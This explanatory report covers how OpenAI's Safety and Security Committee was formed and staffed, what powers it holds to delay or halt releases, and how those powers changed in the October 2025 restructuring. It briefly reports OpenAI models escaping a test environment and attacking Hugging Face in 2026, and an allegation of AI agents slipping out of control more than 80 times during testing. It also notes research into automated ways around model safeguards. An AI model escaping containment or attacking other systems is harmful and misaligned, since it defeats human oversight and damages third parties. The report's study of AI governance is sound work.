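Two weeks before OpenAI formed the committee, it lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Sutskever left first, and Jan Leike followed within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman’s chiefs follows Ilya*). Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved some of its members into other research groups.

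Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced the following week that she was leaving too, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (2024). OpenAI also faced criticism that month over exit agreements under which departing employees could lose vested equity for criticizing the company. OpenAI replied that it had never enforced these terms and would remove them, TIME reported. Leike joined Anthropic on May 28, the day OpenAI announced the committee.

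The timing suggests that the committee was partly a response to the criticism. OpenAI said it formed the committee because it had begun training its next frontier model and expected a new level of capability. Both explanations could be true.

The committee, made up of directors and department heads and chaired by Bret Taylor, was responsible for examining the company's procedures. It did not replace Sutskever and Leike's Superalignment team, which had done technical research, and forming it did nothing to restore that research. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees by dismantling the old*, mistakenly described the committee as a new team with "the same charge", led by Altman.

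In a letter, senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). Replying for the company, Jason Kwon mentioned the safety committee's review, NDTV reported. Because the review was still under way, Kwon could cite it as evidence that OpenAI was examining its safeguards, but not that they were adequate.

### A committee that could only recommend

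OpenAI (2024) named nine initial members. Four were directors: Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five were senior staff: the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng), alignment science (John Schulman) and security (Matt Knight). Including Altman, six of the nine worked for OpenAI.

The committee had 90 days to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards, and would then give recommendations to the full board, which could accept or reject them. OpenAI promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, but made no such promise about those the board rejected. OpenAI also gave the committee no stated power over the model the company was already training.

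The committee's membership probably also made it poorly suited to exercising the board's powers. A board can delegate its powers to a committee of directors, but most of this committee's members were not directors. OpenAI did not say whether the five staff members had votes.

OpenAI said the committee would also consult outside experts, and named two former government officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising the company on security. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) cited TechCrunch's observation that OpenAI had not disclosed how many experts it would consult or how much influence they would have. Both advisers had security backgrounds, so they could help protect models from theft, but perhaps help less in judging whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good.

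Two more directors joined the board and the committee during the review. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined on August 8. In 2023, Kolter's team had developed automated ways to bypass the safeguards of large language models, according to OpenAI (2024). He was therefore well placed to question claims that a model would reliably refuse dangerous requests.

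Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman left OpenAI in early August, so the committee lost its alignment specialist before the 90 days were over. If OpenAI did not replace him and nobody else left, the committee had five outside directors and five employees after Kolter joined. In August, OpenAI still described the committee's job as making recommendations.

### The chief executive as his own reviewer

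The main objection to the first committee was that Altman would be reviewing his own decisions. As a member of the SSC, he helped evaluate the process by which he approved releases, and he could then vote on the committee's recommendations as a director.

The staff members had a similar problem, because Madry and Weng ran much of the safety work under review and all five staff members worked under Altman. Any of them who thought that Leadership was approving releases before the testers had finished would have had to say so in front of Altman, who could influence their team's budget and their career. Pachocki had quit when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, so the outside directors had little reason to expect him to challenge Altman.

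SiliconANGLE (2024) reported concern that a panel of insiders might provide "little or no independent oversight". Fortune described the end of the Superalignment team as part of the same problem, because it left control with "Altman and his allies". The concern was more serious because the previous board had dismissed Altman over his candor six months earlier.

Including employees in a 90-day review was defensible. They knew how the company tested its models, which outside directors who had joined in March could not have learned quickly from documents. Altman could also commit the company to making changes. The directors could still reject the committee's advice or investigate further. This reasoning suits a single review of procedures much better than permanent oversight of releases, where the directors would repeatedly have to judge Altman's decisions.

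The committee seems to have agreed, since its first recommendation was independent governance for safety and security. OpenAI carried this out by replacing most of the committee's members. This counts in the committee's favor, but outsiders do not know whether Altman supported the change or the other directors insisted on it.

### What the committee recommended

OpenAI published the results on September 16, 2024, three weeks after the 90 days ended. In OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company said it was adopting recommendations in five areas:

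- independent governance for safety and security
- stronger security measures
- openness about its safety work
- collaboration with outside organizations
- a single safety framework for developing and monitoring models

Kolter became chair of the new committee, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. OpenAI did not mention any departures in its announcement, but TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff members were stepping down. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, inferred that OpenAI had removed Altman to address concerns about conflicts of interest. Taylor's exit is harder to explain because he was an outside director, not an executive.

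OpenAI also said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on post-release monitoring. Representatives of the safety and security teams would meet with it regularly, and the full board would get periodic briefings.

Regular reports were a large improvement for a board that had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. But "regular" could mean monthly or yearly, and OpenAI did not say whether the reports would still come from the people who ran the tests.

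OpenAI also limited the briefings to "major" releases without defining the word. Executives presumably decide which releases qualify, at least at first. A disagreement like the one over GPT-4 Turbo could therefore keep the SSC from being briefed on a release, unless the directors asked for a list of all planned releases and decided for themselves which were major.

The recommendation on a single framework also gave the committee the power to approve the criteria for launches. OpenAI said it would set these "clearly defined success criteria" in an integrated safety and security framework. Approving the criteria could matter more than reviewing any single model, because a director can object to a weak rule before anyone has money at stake in a particular release. OpenAI did not say whether the framework would be a revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document, or whether executives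 would need the committee's approval to change the criteria later.

### Recommending, delaying and reversing

By September 2024, OpenAI had described three powers that its directors could use if they thought a model was unsafe.

| Power | Who held it | When OpenAI announced it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The SSC | May 2024 | Advise the full board, which could ignore the advice |
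| Delay | The SSC, "along with the full board" | September 2024 | Hold back a release until OpenAI had addressed the safety concerns |
| Reverse | The full board | December 2023 | Overturn a decision by Leadership, or order a different one |

The power to reverse decisions was the broadest, and it already let the full board hold back a release, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* reported in 2023. The power to delay that OpenAI announced therefore made a legal difference only if the committee could use it without the full board.

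Suppose Altman approves a release for Friday, and on Wednesday three of the committee's four members decide that the safeguards need more testing. In May, the committee could only have written to the board. The three could have stopped the release that day if the new committee had the power to act alone. If it needed the full board, which had nine members by then, they would have had two days to find two more votes for a majority of five, with Altman voting and arguing for the release.

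OpenAI's phrase "along with the full board" could mean that the committee and the board each had authority to delay a release, or that they could only do so jointly. The board's written consent of September 15, 2024, on which the attorneys general later relied, probably settles the question, but OpenAI has not published it. Kolter said in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most* (O'Brien, 2025) that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an order, though he may not have chosen the word carefully in an interview.

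The announcement also left open who would decide when a delay should end. If the committee had to agree that OpenAI had dealt with its concerns, it could delay a model indefinitely, which would amount to a veto. If executives could decide this themselves, they could end the delay after a few more tests. The committee had four members, so it could also split evenly, and the release would then presumably go ahead.

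Delaying a release has an advantage over reversing a decision, because a reversal could come after the public already has the model. But the directors can delay a release only if they know about it in time, and OpenAI did not say how long before a launch it would brief them. A committee briefed the day before would have little time to find a reason for a delay.

The committee's power to delay releases also covered less than the full board's power to reverse decisions. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the processes guiding both development and release, but the only specific power it announced was to delay releases. A model can be dangerous while staff are still training or testing it, as OpenAI's models were when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The full board could reverse a decision to continue developing such a model, but delaying its release would not have stopped the training.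 The committee did not control the tests either. Morris wrote that it could now "supervise safety evaluations", but OpenAI had promised only to brief it on them.

### What "independent" meant

Independence normally means that a board committee's members do not work for the company and have no other ties that would compromise their judgment. The new committee met the first condition. Business Insider's *Sam Altman is leaving a key OpenAI board* (2024) noted that only independent directors now sat on it, and suggested that this should satisfy some of the company's critics. This did not settle whether the directors' business ties compromised their judgment, but D'Angelo, at least, had shown in November 2023 that he was willing to act against Altman.

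heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* was less impressed. The German technology site called the committee "(almost) independent" because all its members also sat on OpenAI's board. It contrasted the committee with Meta's Oversight Board, whose members hold no other positions at Meta and whose decisions about content the company has to follow. It also reported that the committee would have 90 days to act on safety concerns, but this was a misunderstanding. The 90 days were the length of the first review, and OpenAI set no deadline for the new committee.

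As directors, the four members had some advantages over an outside panel like Meta's. They owed legal duties to the charity's mission, and the board could delegate its own authority to them. An outside panel would have had only the powers that OpenAI granted it by contract or promised in a policy. It would have been freer to criticize the company, but perhaps less able to give it orders. Removing the staff members let the SSC exercise the board's powers, which was as important as removing the conflict of interest.

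The committee still depended on the full board, which had created it and could presumably change its members or abolish it. The five directors outside the committee (Taylor, Altman, Summers, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Fidji Simo) were a majority of the nine. Altman no longer took part in the committee's discussions, but he could vote on its future and attend the board's safety briefings. There is no sign that the other directors threatened the committee in 2024, but its members would have known that they needed support from other directors to win a serious dispute with Altman.

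The new committee's dependence on management for information was a bigger weakness. The first committee had included the people who ran the tests, but the new one had to rely on briefings. Removing employees caused this problem but was probably still the right choice, because an expert who answers to Altman can explain a test result without being free to oppose him. However, OpenAI did not say that the committee would have its own staff or budget, and its September announcement did not mention Joyce, Carlin or any other outside advisers.

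Regular meetings with the safety teams could help, especially if staff could speak to the directors without their managers present, but OpenAI did not say whether they could. If executives chose who attended and what they presented, the directors would hear little beyond the official briefing. An employee with a dissenting view would need another way to reach them.

Kolter could fill part of the gap. He was the only one of the four members whose main work was AI research, and he could ask what the testers had tried and how hard they had tried. But he was also running a university department, so he could hardly repeat the tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, thought Kolter was a good choice. Calvin told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. The committee did not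 get a second specialist in AI safety research until 2026, when Christiano joined (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that independent directors were not enough. Without outside oversight, they wrote, self-regulation would "end up unenforceable", even if everyone involved had good intentions. They wrote this before the SSC became independent, but the argument still applies to it. If executives had withheld a test result or ignored a delay in 2024, the committee could have complained to the board, but a regulator might not have found out. At the same time, according to TIME, OpenAI was lobbying against a California bill that would have required developers to adopt safety protocols, although more than 30 current and former employees supported the bill.

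### The o1 review and the months after it

The first release that OpenAI publicly linked to the committee was o1, a series of models that work through a problem at length before answering. In the September announcement, OpenAI said the SSC had examined the criteria for deciding whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of o1's safety evaluations. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment.

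This is evidence that directors looked at an individual model as well as general procedures. Reviewing the criteria was also more useful than reading the results alone, since a model can pass a test that is too easy. But OpenAI did not say in the announcement how long the directors spent on the review, what they asked or whether they requested changes, so it could have been anything from a short presentation to a careful examination.

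The o1 review also provides little evidence of how an independent committee would behave. OpenAI had already released the first o1 models when it announced that the SSC "will become" independent, so the committee that examined o1 was probably the old one, which included Altman and the remaining staff experts. If so, the people responsible for the model took part in the directors' review of it, unless they stepped aside.

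The directors may have had better evidence about o1 than about earlier models. The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes tested o1-preview and o1 for dangerous capabilities under agreements with OpenAI. The committee could have used their findings to check what management told it, but OpenAI did not say whether the committee saw the findings directly or only in a summary by executives.

The SSC's oversight came on top of the Safety Advisory Group's advice and Leadership's decision, and replaced neither. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a public account of the model's abilities and risks from early 2025, refers to a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework.

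OpenAI described the committee's role again in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which it prepared for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. OpenAI wrote that the SSC oversees major releases and "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". This time it did not mention the full board, and this omission supports the view that the committee could act alone. The April 2025 framework supports the opposite view, because it left reversals to the board.

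## What safety powers did the October 2025 restructuring keep?

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up managing the business but kept the power to stop it from releasing a model. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can apparently block a release without a vote of the full board, even if the model is below every risk threshold OpenAI has set. OpenAI promised this to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court if the company breaks that promise. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its rights.

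### From ending nonprofit control to keeping it

OpenAI restructured partly because of its investors. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business with ordinary shares and no cap on profits, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. In December OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control" its operations. The nonprofit would have its own staff and do charitable work in areas like health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain concluded that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

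Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review that October after hearing of the plan, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to Bonta, also mentions talks with both offices, along with the board's own deliberations and advice from civic leaders. Pressure from the regulators probably mattered, though it is hard to say how much.

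The May plan was weaker on safety than the final agreements. OpenAI's lawyers promised that the nonprofit could appoint the PBC's directors and remove them "at any time, for any reason". But they wrote that the directors would have to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affected, which is the normal rule for a Delaware PBC. Not For Private Gain objected that a controlling shareholder could not make the company put the mission first, as the nonprofit could while it managed the business.

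By October, the attorneys general had obtained a safety and security exception to the balancing rule, and a committee with the power to intervene. California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding between Bonta and the nonprofit, dated October 27, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, after obtaining largely the same commitments. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions.

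### Class N shares

The nonprofit holds all of the Class N shares. As long as it keeps them, its board alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The nonprofit's board decides whether to give up the shares.

The PBC's charter also lets other stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. This would be difficult if the nonprofit objected. When the recapitalization closed, the nonprofit held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If each percentage point carries equal votes, Microsoft and holders of about 40 of those 47 points would have to agree. Even then, the nonprofit could appoint a replacement with the same views as the removed director. However, the nonprofit's share of the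 vote falls as the company issues new stock, and Not For Private Gain estimated that a funding round in March 2026 might have reduced the nonprofit's stake to about 22%.

The memorandum also protects the nonprofit's control of the company. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or create most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors. These limits could matter soon because OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or earlier.

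Class N shares are poorly suited to stopping a particular release, because they let the nonprofit choose the PBC's directors but not instruct them. The nonprofit would have to replace enough directors to change the company's decision, and by then the model might already be released.

### The mission-only rule

Under the PBC's charter, directors dealing with safety and security must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also applies to SSC members' decisions. A director therefore can't treat lost customers or a lower share price before a stock market listing as a reason not to delay the release of a risky model. The rule should also exclude the nonprofit's own financial interest, because the nonprofit is a stockholder.

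But the rule does not require caution, because a director could argue in good faith that a delay would harm the mission by keeping a useful model from patients or letting a less careful competitor get ahead. A director could also present a financial argument as one about the mission. In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers justified the restructuring by saying that without more capital, OpenAI might fall behind companies with no charitable mission. A director could make the same argument for releasing a profitable model. The rule works best against directors who openly put shareholders first, and few are likely to do so in a recorded meeting.

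The rule is also narrower than the one it replaced, which put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain criticized the new rule for not explicitly covering other matters where mission and profit might conflict, such as lobbying.

### The committee's authority

The SSC belongs to the nonprofit and cannot move to the PBC. Its authority comes from the nonprofit board's unanimous written consent of September 15, 2024. Such a consent requires every director's written approval, so Altman presumably approved it. Only the short passage quoted in the memorandum is public. It makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the affiliates it controls, for both the development and the deployment of models.

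In the memorandum, the PBC and the nonprofit also agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, because the power to oversee and review does not necessarily include a veto. The committee needed a contract because the nonprofit no longer manages the company, and a committee of one corporation's board can't normally give orders to another corporation. OpenAI must send the contract and any material amendments to Bonta's office but does not have to publish them.

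The word "effective" suggests that a refusal by the committee has to stop the company in practice, whatever the procedure. The Delaware Department of Justice's description of the SSC as "a critical decision maker" supports this reading. But the approval right has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which could make it narrow. If the SSC was reviewing only major releases in October 2025, the PBC could argue that it doesn't need approval for smaller ones or for starting a large training run. Outsiders can't judge this argument because they don't know what the practice was.

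The power to halt releases is much clearer. The SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to require measures that reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release". In 2024, OpenAI had left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the full board. The memorandum gives the power to the committee without mentioning the full board, and treats it as one the committee already had. The committee can also ask for milder measures, such as more tests or a release limited to trusted customers.

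The halting power does not explicitly cover training, and neither did the power to delay releases that OpenAI announced in 2024. The SSC may be able to stop dangerous training through its approval right, since it oversees model development, but executives could reply that the memorandum mentions halting only releases.

### How the nonprofit could weaken the committee

The nonprofit's board can still change the SSC's authority. It must notify Bonta in advance of any material change, but the memorandum sets no notice period and gives him no veto.

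Some other changes have stricter notice rules. The nonprofit must give Bonta at least 21 days' written notice, with all the material facts, before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. The list does not include cutting the SSC's powers, although that could harm safety more than moving a headquarters.

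The memorandum also protects the committee's authority better than it protects the members' positions. It names Zico Kolter as chair at the time of the recapitalization but does not commit OpenAI to keeping him. The nonprofit's board could presumably replace members who had blocked a release, and it might not have to notify Bonta, because the committee's authority would not change.

### The chair and the second director

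The SSC's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the PBC. The chair can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives everything regularly sent to the PBC's directors, plus any other information they get about AI safety and security. Microsoft's observer had a similar role at the nonprofit's board meetings in 2024, but Kolter, the SSC's chair, has a duty to the mission and can use what he learns to persuade the committee to act.

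This improves on 2023, when outside directors learned of Microsoft's test in India by chance. However, the chair's right covers only what the PBC's directors receive. If executives don't tell those directors about a failed test, the memorandum gives the chair no separate right to hear about it.

By late October 2026, OpenAI also had to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The California memorandum calls for a "current" director, which suggests that someone on both boards would leave the PBC's. OpenAI apparently read it this way too, since it said a second director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware announcement says only that the nonprofit would have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who were not on the PBC's board.

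In September 2026, OpenAI appointed a new director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accepts that this met the requirement, "but just barely". Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies the Delaware wording, but whether it satisfies the California wording is more debatable because he was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum.

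The difference affects how independent the nonprofit's board is. Moving a director off the PBC's board would have reduced the number of people on both boards to eight, whereas adding Christiano left it at nine, out of 11 nonprofit directors. But his appointment may have done more for the SSC than a transfer would have, because he is unlikely to approve releases automatically. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

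### Staff and resources

The PBC must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The PBC can't end this arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

These are strong rights on paper. The SSC could presumably ask the PBC's engineers to repeat a test, or request access to an unreleased model for outside experts to examine. But the right belongs to the nonprofit as a whole, and the memorandum sets aside no staff or money for the committee. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates what the agreement requires when it says that OpenAI's nonprofit must staff the SSC properly.

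Borrowed employees would still answer to the PBC's managers, so the committee would need its own staff or consultants to get an independent opinion. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone overseeing the company full-time.

### A model below every threshold

Suppose the PBC develops a chatbot that is unusually good at changing people's political opinions. The Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, and the model is below the threshold in every category the framework does cover. The executives therefore approve it without special safeguards and plan to release it on Monday.

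Kolter hears about the plan at a PBC board meeting on Thursday and calls the SSC together. Most of its members want to know how the chatbot affects voters before millions of people use it. The executives reply that the model has passed every test, but the SSC can act even when the thresholds permit a release. The committee tells the PBC to hold the model back until researchers have tested it on volunteers. If the PBC complies, neither full board has to vote.

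The executives could also reply that political persuasion is not a "safety and security" issue, so the committee has no authority over it. The memorandum does not define the phrase or specify who decides what it covers, though the unpublished contract may. If the executives took the dispute to the PBC's board, its directors could not support them on the ground that a delay would cost money, but the directors could still conclude that releasing the chatbot was better for the mission.

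If the PBC released the model anyway, the nonprofit could presumably sue it for breaking the contract or replace its directors. But the SSC might need the full nonprofit board to do either, and nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the PBC board they would be acting against. Bonta could go to court over the memorandum. Unless a judge intervened before Monday, the public would get the chatbot first, although the PBC could still withdraw it.

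### Control before and after

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's directors could have told the company to hold back the same chatbot without having to show that persuasion was a safety issue.

| Subject | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the business | The nonprofit's board has full control | The PBC's board manages it, and the nonprofit appoints that board |
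| Stopping a release | The nonprofit's full board can do it, but the SSC's power to act alone is unclear | The SSC can do it |
| Mission and profit | The mission comes first in every decision | Only the mission counts on safety and security, while directors balance several interests on other matters |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The nonprofit's board can do it | The PBC's board presumably does it |
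| AGI | The nonprofit has the right to govern it | The nonprofit has no special right over it |
| Attorneys general | They can enforce the directors' duties to the charity | They can also enforce specific promises about the PBC |

The SSC's powers became clearer, and OpenAI can no longer drop them as easily as it could change the Preparedness Framework. But the nonprofit lost authority over many decisions that affect safety indirectly. For example, the PBC decides how much computing power to give its safety researchers, how soon to schedule a launch and whether to pay managers more for meeting the date. The SSC could object to any of these decisions if "safety and security" has a broad meaning, but the nonprofit's earlier authority didn't depend on how that phrase was defined.

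The nonprofit also lost the claim to govern AGI that Altman had described to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, and with it the option of not selling AGI at all. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss" but acknowledged that such a right would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

OpenAI kept its Charter, a statement of principles that the PBC must publish and use in carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a careful, like-minded project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and *Not For Private Gain* argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

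The December 2024 proposal would have given the nonprofit no special role in safety. Jennings and Bonta can fairly say they saved a lot compared with that plan, and even Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on it. But compared with the structure OpenAI had from 2019, the nonprofit lost more than it gained.

### Directors on both boards

Critics complained most about the overlap between the two boards. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, said the SSC needed more independence to be effective. Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten nonprofit directors before Christiano's appointment as having business ties to OpenAI, including the chair, Bret Taylor, whose company Sierra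 builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

OpenAI says that it put nearly the same people on both boards to keep the mission and commercial success aligned and to avoid "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. A separate nonprofit board might know as little about the company as the outside directors did in 2023, while directors who sit on both boards learn about its plans at every PBC meeting. They can also act quickly if they want to stop a release, because they already have authority over the company.

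The attorneys general also tried to reduce the conflict by requiring directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their different duties, though the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. The mission-only rule does more to reduce the conflict, because it gives these directors the same legal duty on both boards when they deal with safety.

Even with a shared legal duty, directors who approved a launch plan for the PBC may be reluctant to support the SSC if it later wants to stop the launch. They would also be judging colleagues, or themselves, if the nonprofit's board considered removing PBC directors for ignoring the committee. The two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board can raise the matter, but they need four more votes for a majority.

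The nonprofit also has a financial reason to want the company to grow. Besides its 26% stake, worth about $130 billion when the recapitalization closed, it holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold. Not For Private Gain warns that this financial interest could bias the SSC toward speed. OpenAI presents it as a benefit because the charity would have more money to spend. The warrant is probably a smaller problem than the overlap, because OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price after 15 years. The nonprofit therefore has little reason to rush a single release and should want to avoid a disaster that could ruin the company.

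### Terms the public cannot read

The terms that would show how much power the SSC has are mostly secret. OpenAI has not published the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, the 2024 written consent or the agreement on resources. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, told CalMatters that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, but that much would depend on who its members were and their relationship to OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for more details about what would keep the nonprofit independent.

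The secrecy makes the undefined phrase "safety and security" a bigger problem. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the relevant language and to reveal whether the SSC had reviewed its Pentagon contract. A military contract could easily raise safety questions without involving a new model, so whether the SSC reviewed this one would be a good test of how broadly OpenAI reads the phrase. OpenAI may have commercial reasons to keep parts of these documents private, but it is hard to see why those reasons would apply to a definition of the committee's powers.

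Bonta's office should at least have the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, so he can judge whether the approval right is as strong as OpenAI promised, but the public has to rely on his judgment.

### The attorneys general as enforcers

Both attorneys general promised to keep watching OpenAI. Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized", and that his office would be "keeping a close eye" on the company. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The memorandum requires senior people from the PBC to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. It doesn't require meetings with the SSC, whose members would know the most about a dispute over a release.

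California's courts can hear disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and only the nonprofit and Bonta are parties. If the PBC ignored the SSC, Bonta might have to sue the nonprofit for failing to control the company, rather than sue the company directly under the memorandum. He could also use his general power over charities to argue that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duties.

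Some critics doubted from the start that this would be enough. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to a fully independent organization. Its model was Blue Cross of California, which gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked Bonta in 2026 to evaluate whether the nonprofit's governance and its compliance with the memorandum provided enough independent oversight.

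Bonta has since sued OpenAI, though not over the memorandum. After the attack on Hugging Face he opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September 2026 he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the nonprofit and the PBC, alleging that they had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which would apply even to an AI company with no nonprofit or safety committee. These laws also suit the case better, because the memorandum mostly covers who may make safety decisions, while Bonta is suing over the decisions themselves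 and wants civil penalties.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, Bonta would probably struggle to find out in time that executives had ignored the SSC, unless one of its members told him, which the memorandum does not require.

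## Has the committee delayed or stopped anything?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed models, according to its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice. No public record shows the committee blocking a release outright or stopping a training run. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, and OpenAI then released a different model that it had rated Critical for hacking ability. OpenAI said it was briefing the committee after the attack, but its main public accounts do not show whether the directors had known about the warning signs or agreed to the release.

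### Two formal requests

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman on May 12, 2026 that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before a final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

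This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to presentations. Kolter was defending his own committee's work, but he gave a specific number under oath, in a trial where Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit OpenAI's safety record. OpenAI presumably also has records that would show if he was wrong.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. Kolter's description would fit both a two-day wait for a missing document and a two-month wait for better safeguards. He became chair in September 2024, so the requests probably came between then and May 2026. Some or all may predate the October 2025 recapitalization, in which case they would be little evidence of how the contractual approval right that the attorneys general obtained works.

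The informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's power than the formal requests. If executives held a model back while they collected data for the directors, they probably did not think they could release it without the committee's agreement. The directors also asked for more than management had first given them, which the outside directors of 2023 rarely managed to do.

The lack of pushback could mean that executives accepted the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. Nobody has described a case in which the directors wanted to hold back an important model for months and Altman wanted to release it. The testimony therefore shows that the committee can delay a model when executives go along, but not what happens when they resist.

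It is also unclear how often the committee missed a problem. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim. Neither Kolter's quoted testimony nor OpenAI's public record mentions any committee concerns about the release.

### A committee without known staff

Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified on the same day. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety".

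Not For Private Gain objected that Taylor had left out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. The criticism is a little harsh, because the question was about research, and the nonprofit can supervise a laboratory without having its own. But Taylor could have mentioned the SSC, whose job is to check whether the PBC ensures safety. If Taylor, who chairs both boards, thinks of the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants, he may not see much need to give the committee a staff.

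In early September 2026, the nonprofit had no publicly known employee whose job was to oversee the PBC. It had made its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the recapitalization, and the known hires work on grants and general operations. One of them, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads its grantmaking on resilience to AI risks. The nonprofit also still had no chief executive, though it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

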